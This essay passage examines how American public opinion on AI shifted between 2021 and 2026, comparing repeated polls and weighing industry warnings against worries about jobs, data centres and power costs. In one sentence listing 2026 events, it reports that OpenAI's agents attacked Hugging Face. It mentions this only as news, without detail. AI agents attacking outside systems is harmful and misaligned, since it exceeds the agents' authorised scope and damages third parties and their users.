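Much of the public's worry about AI predates the warnings of 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports on a 2023 poll of 1,001 Americans that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute. In that poll, 72 percent wanted to slow AI down, and 82 percent did not trust companies to regulate themselves. At that time Altman was still telling Americans to cheer on OpenAI's progress, and the companies' call for a slowdown came three years later.

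Several pollsters have repeated the same question over time, which is better evidence of change than comparing different polls.

| Pollster | Answer | Results over time |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 37% in 2021, 50% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Bentley University and Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% in 2025, nearly 40% in 2026 |
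| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% in late 2024, 30% in August 2026 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September 2026 |

The Quinnipiac results are the most revealing. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that concern rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026, when Quinnipiac questioned 1,397 adults. Over the next six months, Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees signed a letter, Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay. After these events, the share expecting more harm than good was two points lower than in March. Even allowing for sampling error in both polls, that share is unlikely to have risen by more than about three points.

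However, Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of losing control of AI without expecting it to harm their daily life. To detect that change, Quinnipiac would have needed to ask about human survival in both March and September. Reuters and Ipsos found a three-point rise in September, but that is about the sampling error of a single poll of that size.

Warnings about AI also began well before April 2026. Earlier that year, Amodei had predicted an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market, and Quinnipiac found in March that 70 percent of Americans expected fewer jobs because of AI, 14 points more than a year before. His prediction might have contributed to the increase, or news of layoffs might have prompted both. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited by* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 in which 71 percent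 worried that AI would put many people permanently out of work and 47 percent called it bad for humanity.

The Bentley and Gallup surveys suggest that warnings do not steadily raise alarm. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes towards AI improved for two years after the 2023 extinction statement, then turned negative in 2026. The fall was steepest among young adults. Semafor adds that nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, which people starting their careers have the most reason to worry about.

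Some hostility also comes from concerns about electricity and land, which have little to do with extinction. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of power costs, water use and noise. Someone who lives next to a construction site may tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good without ever having heard of Jacob Coxon.

Pollsters could separate these influences better by following the same people over time. If they had questioned a panel on 7 September, the day before Coxon's post, and again a week later, they could have compared people who had read about him with those who had not. This comparison would be imperfect, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read such news, but it would be much better than comparing separate national samples taken months apart.

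People in many countries can read the companies' warnings, so opinion outside the United States is another check on whether those warnings drive public feeling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59 percent of respondents in a 2025 Ipsos survey covering a large group of countries thought the benefits of AI products and services outweighed the drawbacks, up from 55 percent in 2024. Quinnipiac found that Americans were becoming more pessimistic at around the same time. The pollsters asked different questions, and an average across countries can hide opposite trends in individual countries. Still, the contrast suggests that local experience, such as jobs, electricity bills and trust in government, affects how people see AI at least as much as what its makers say.
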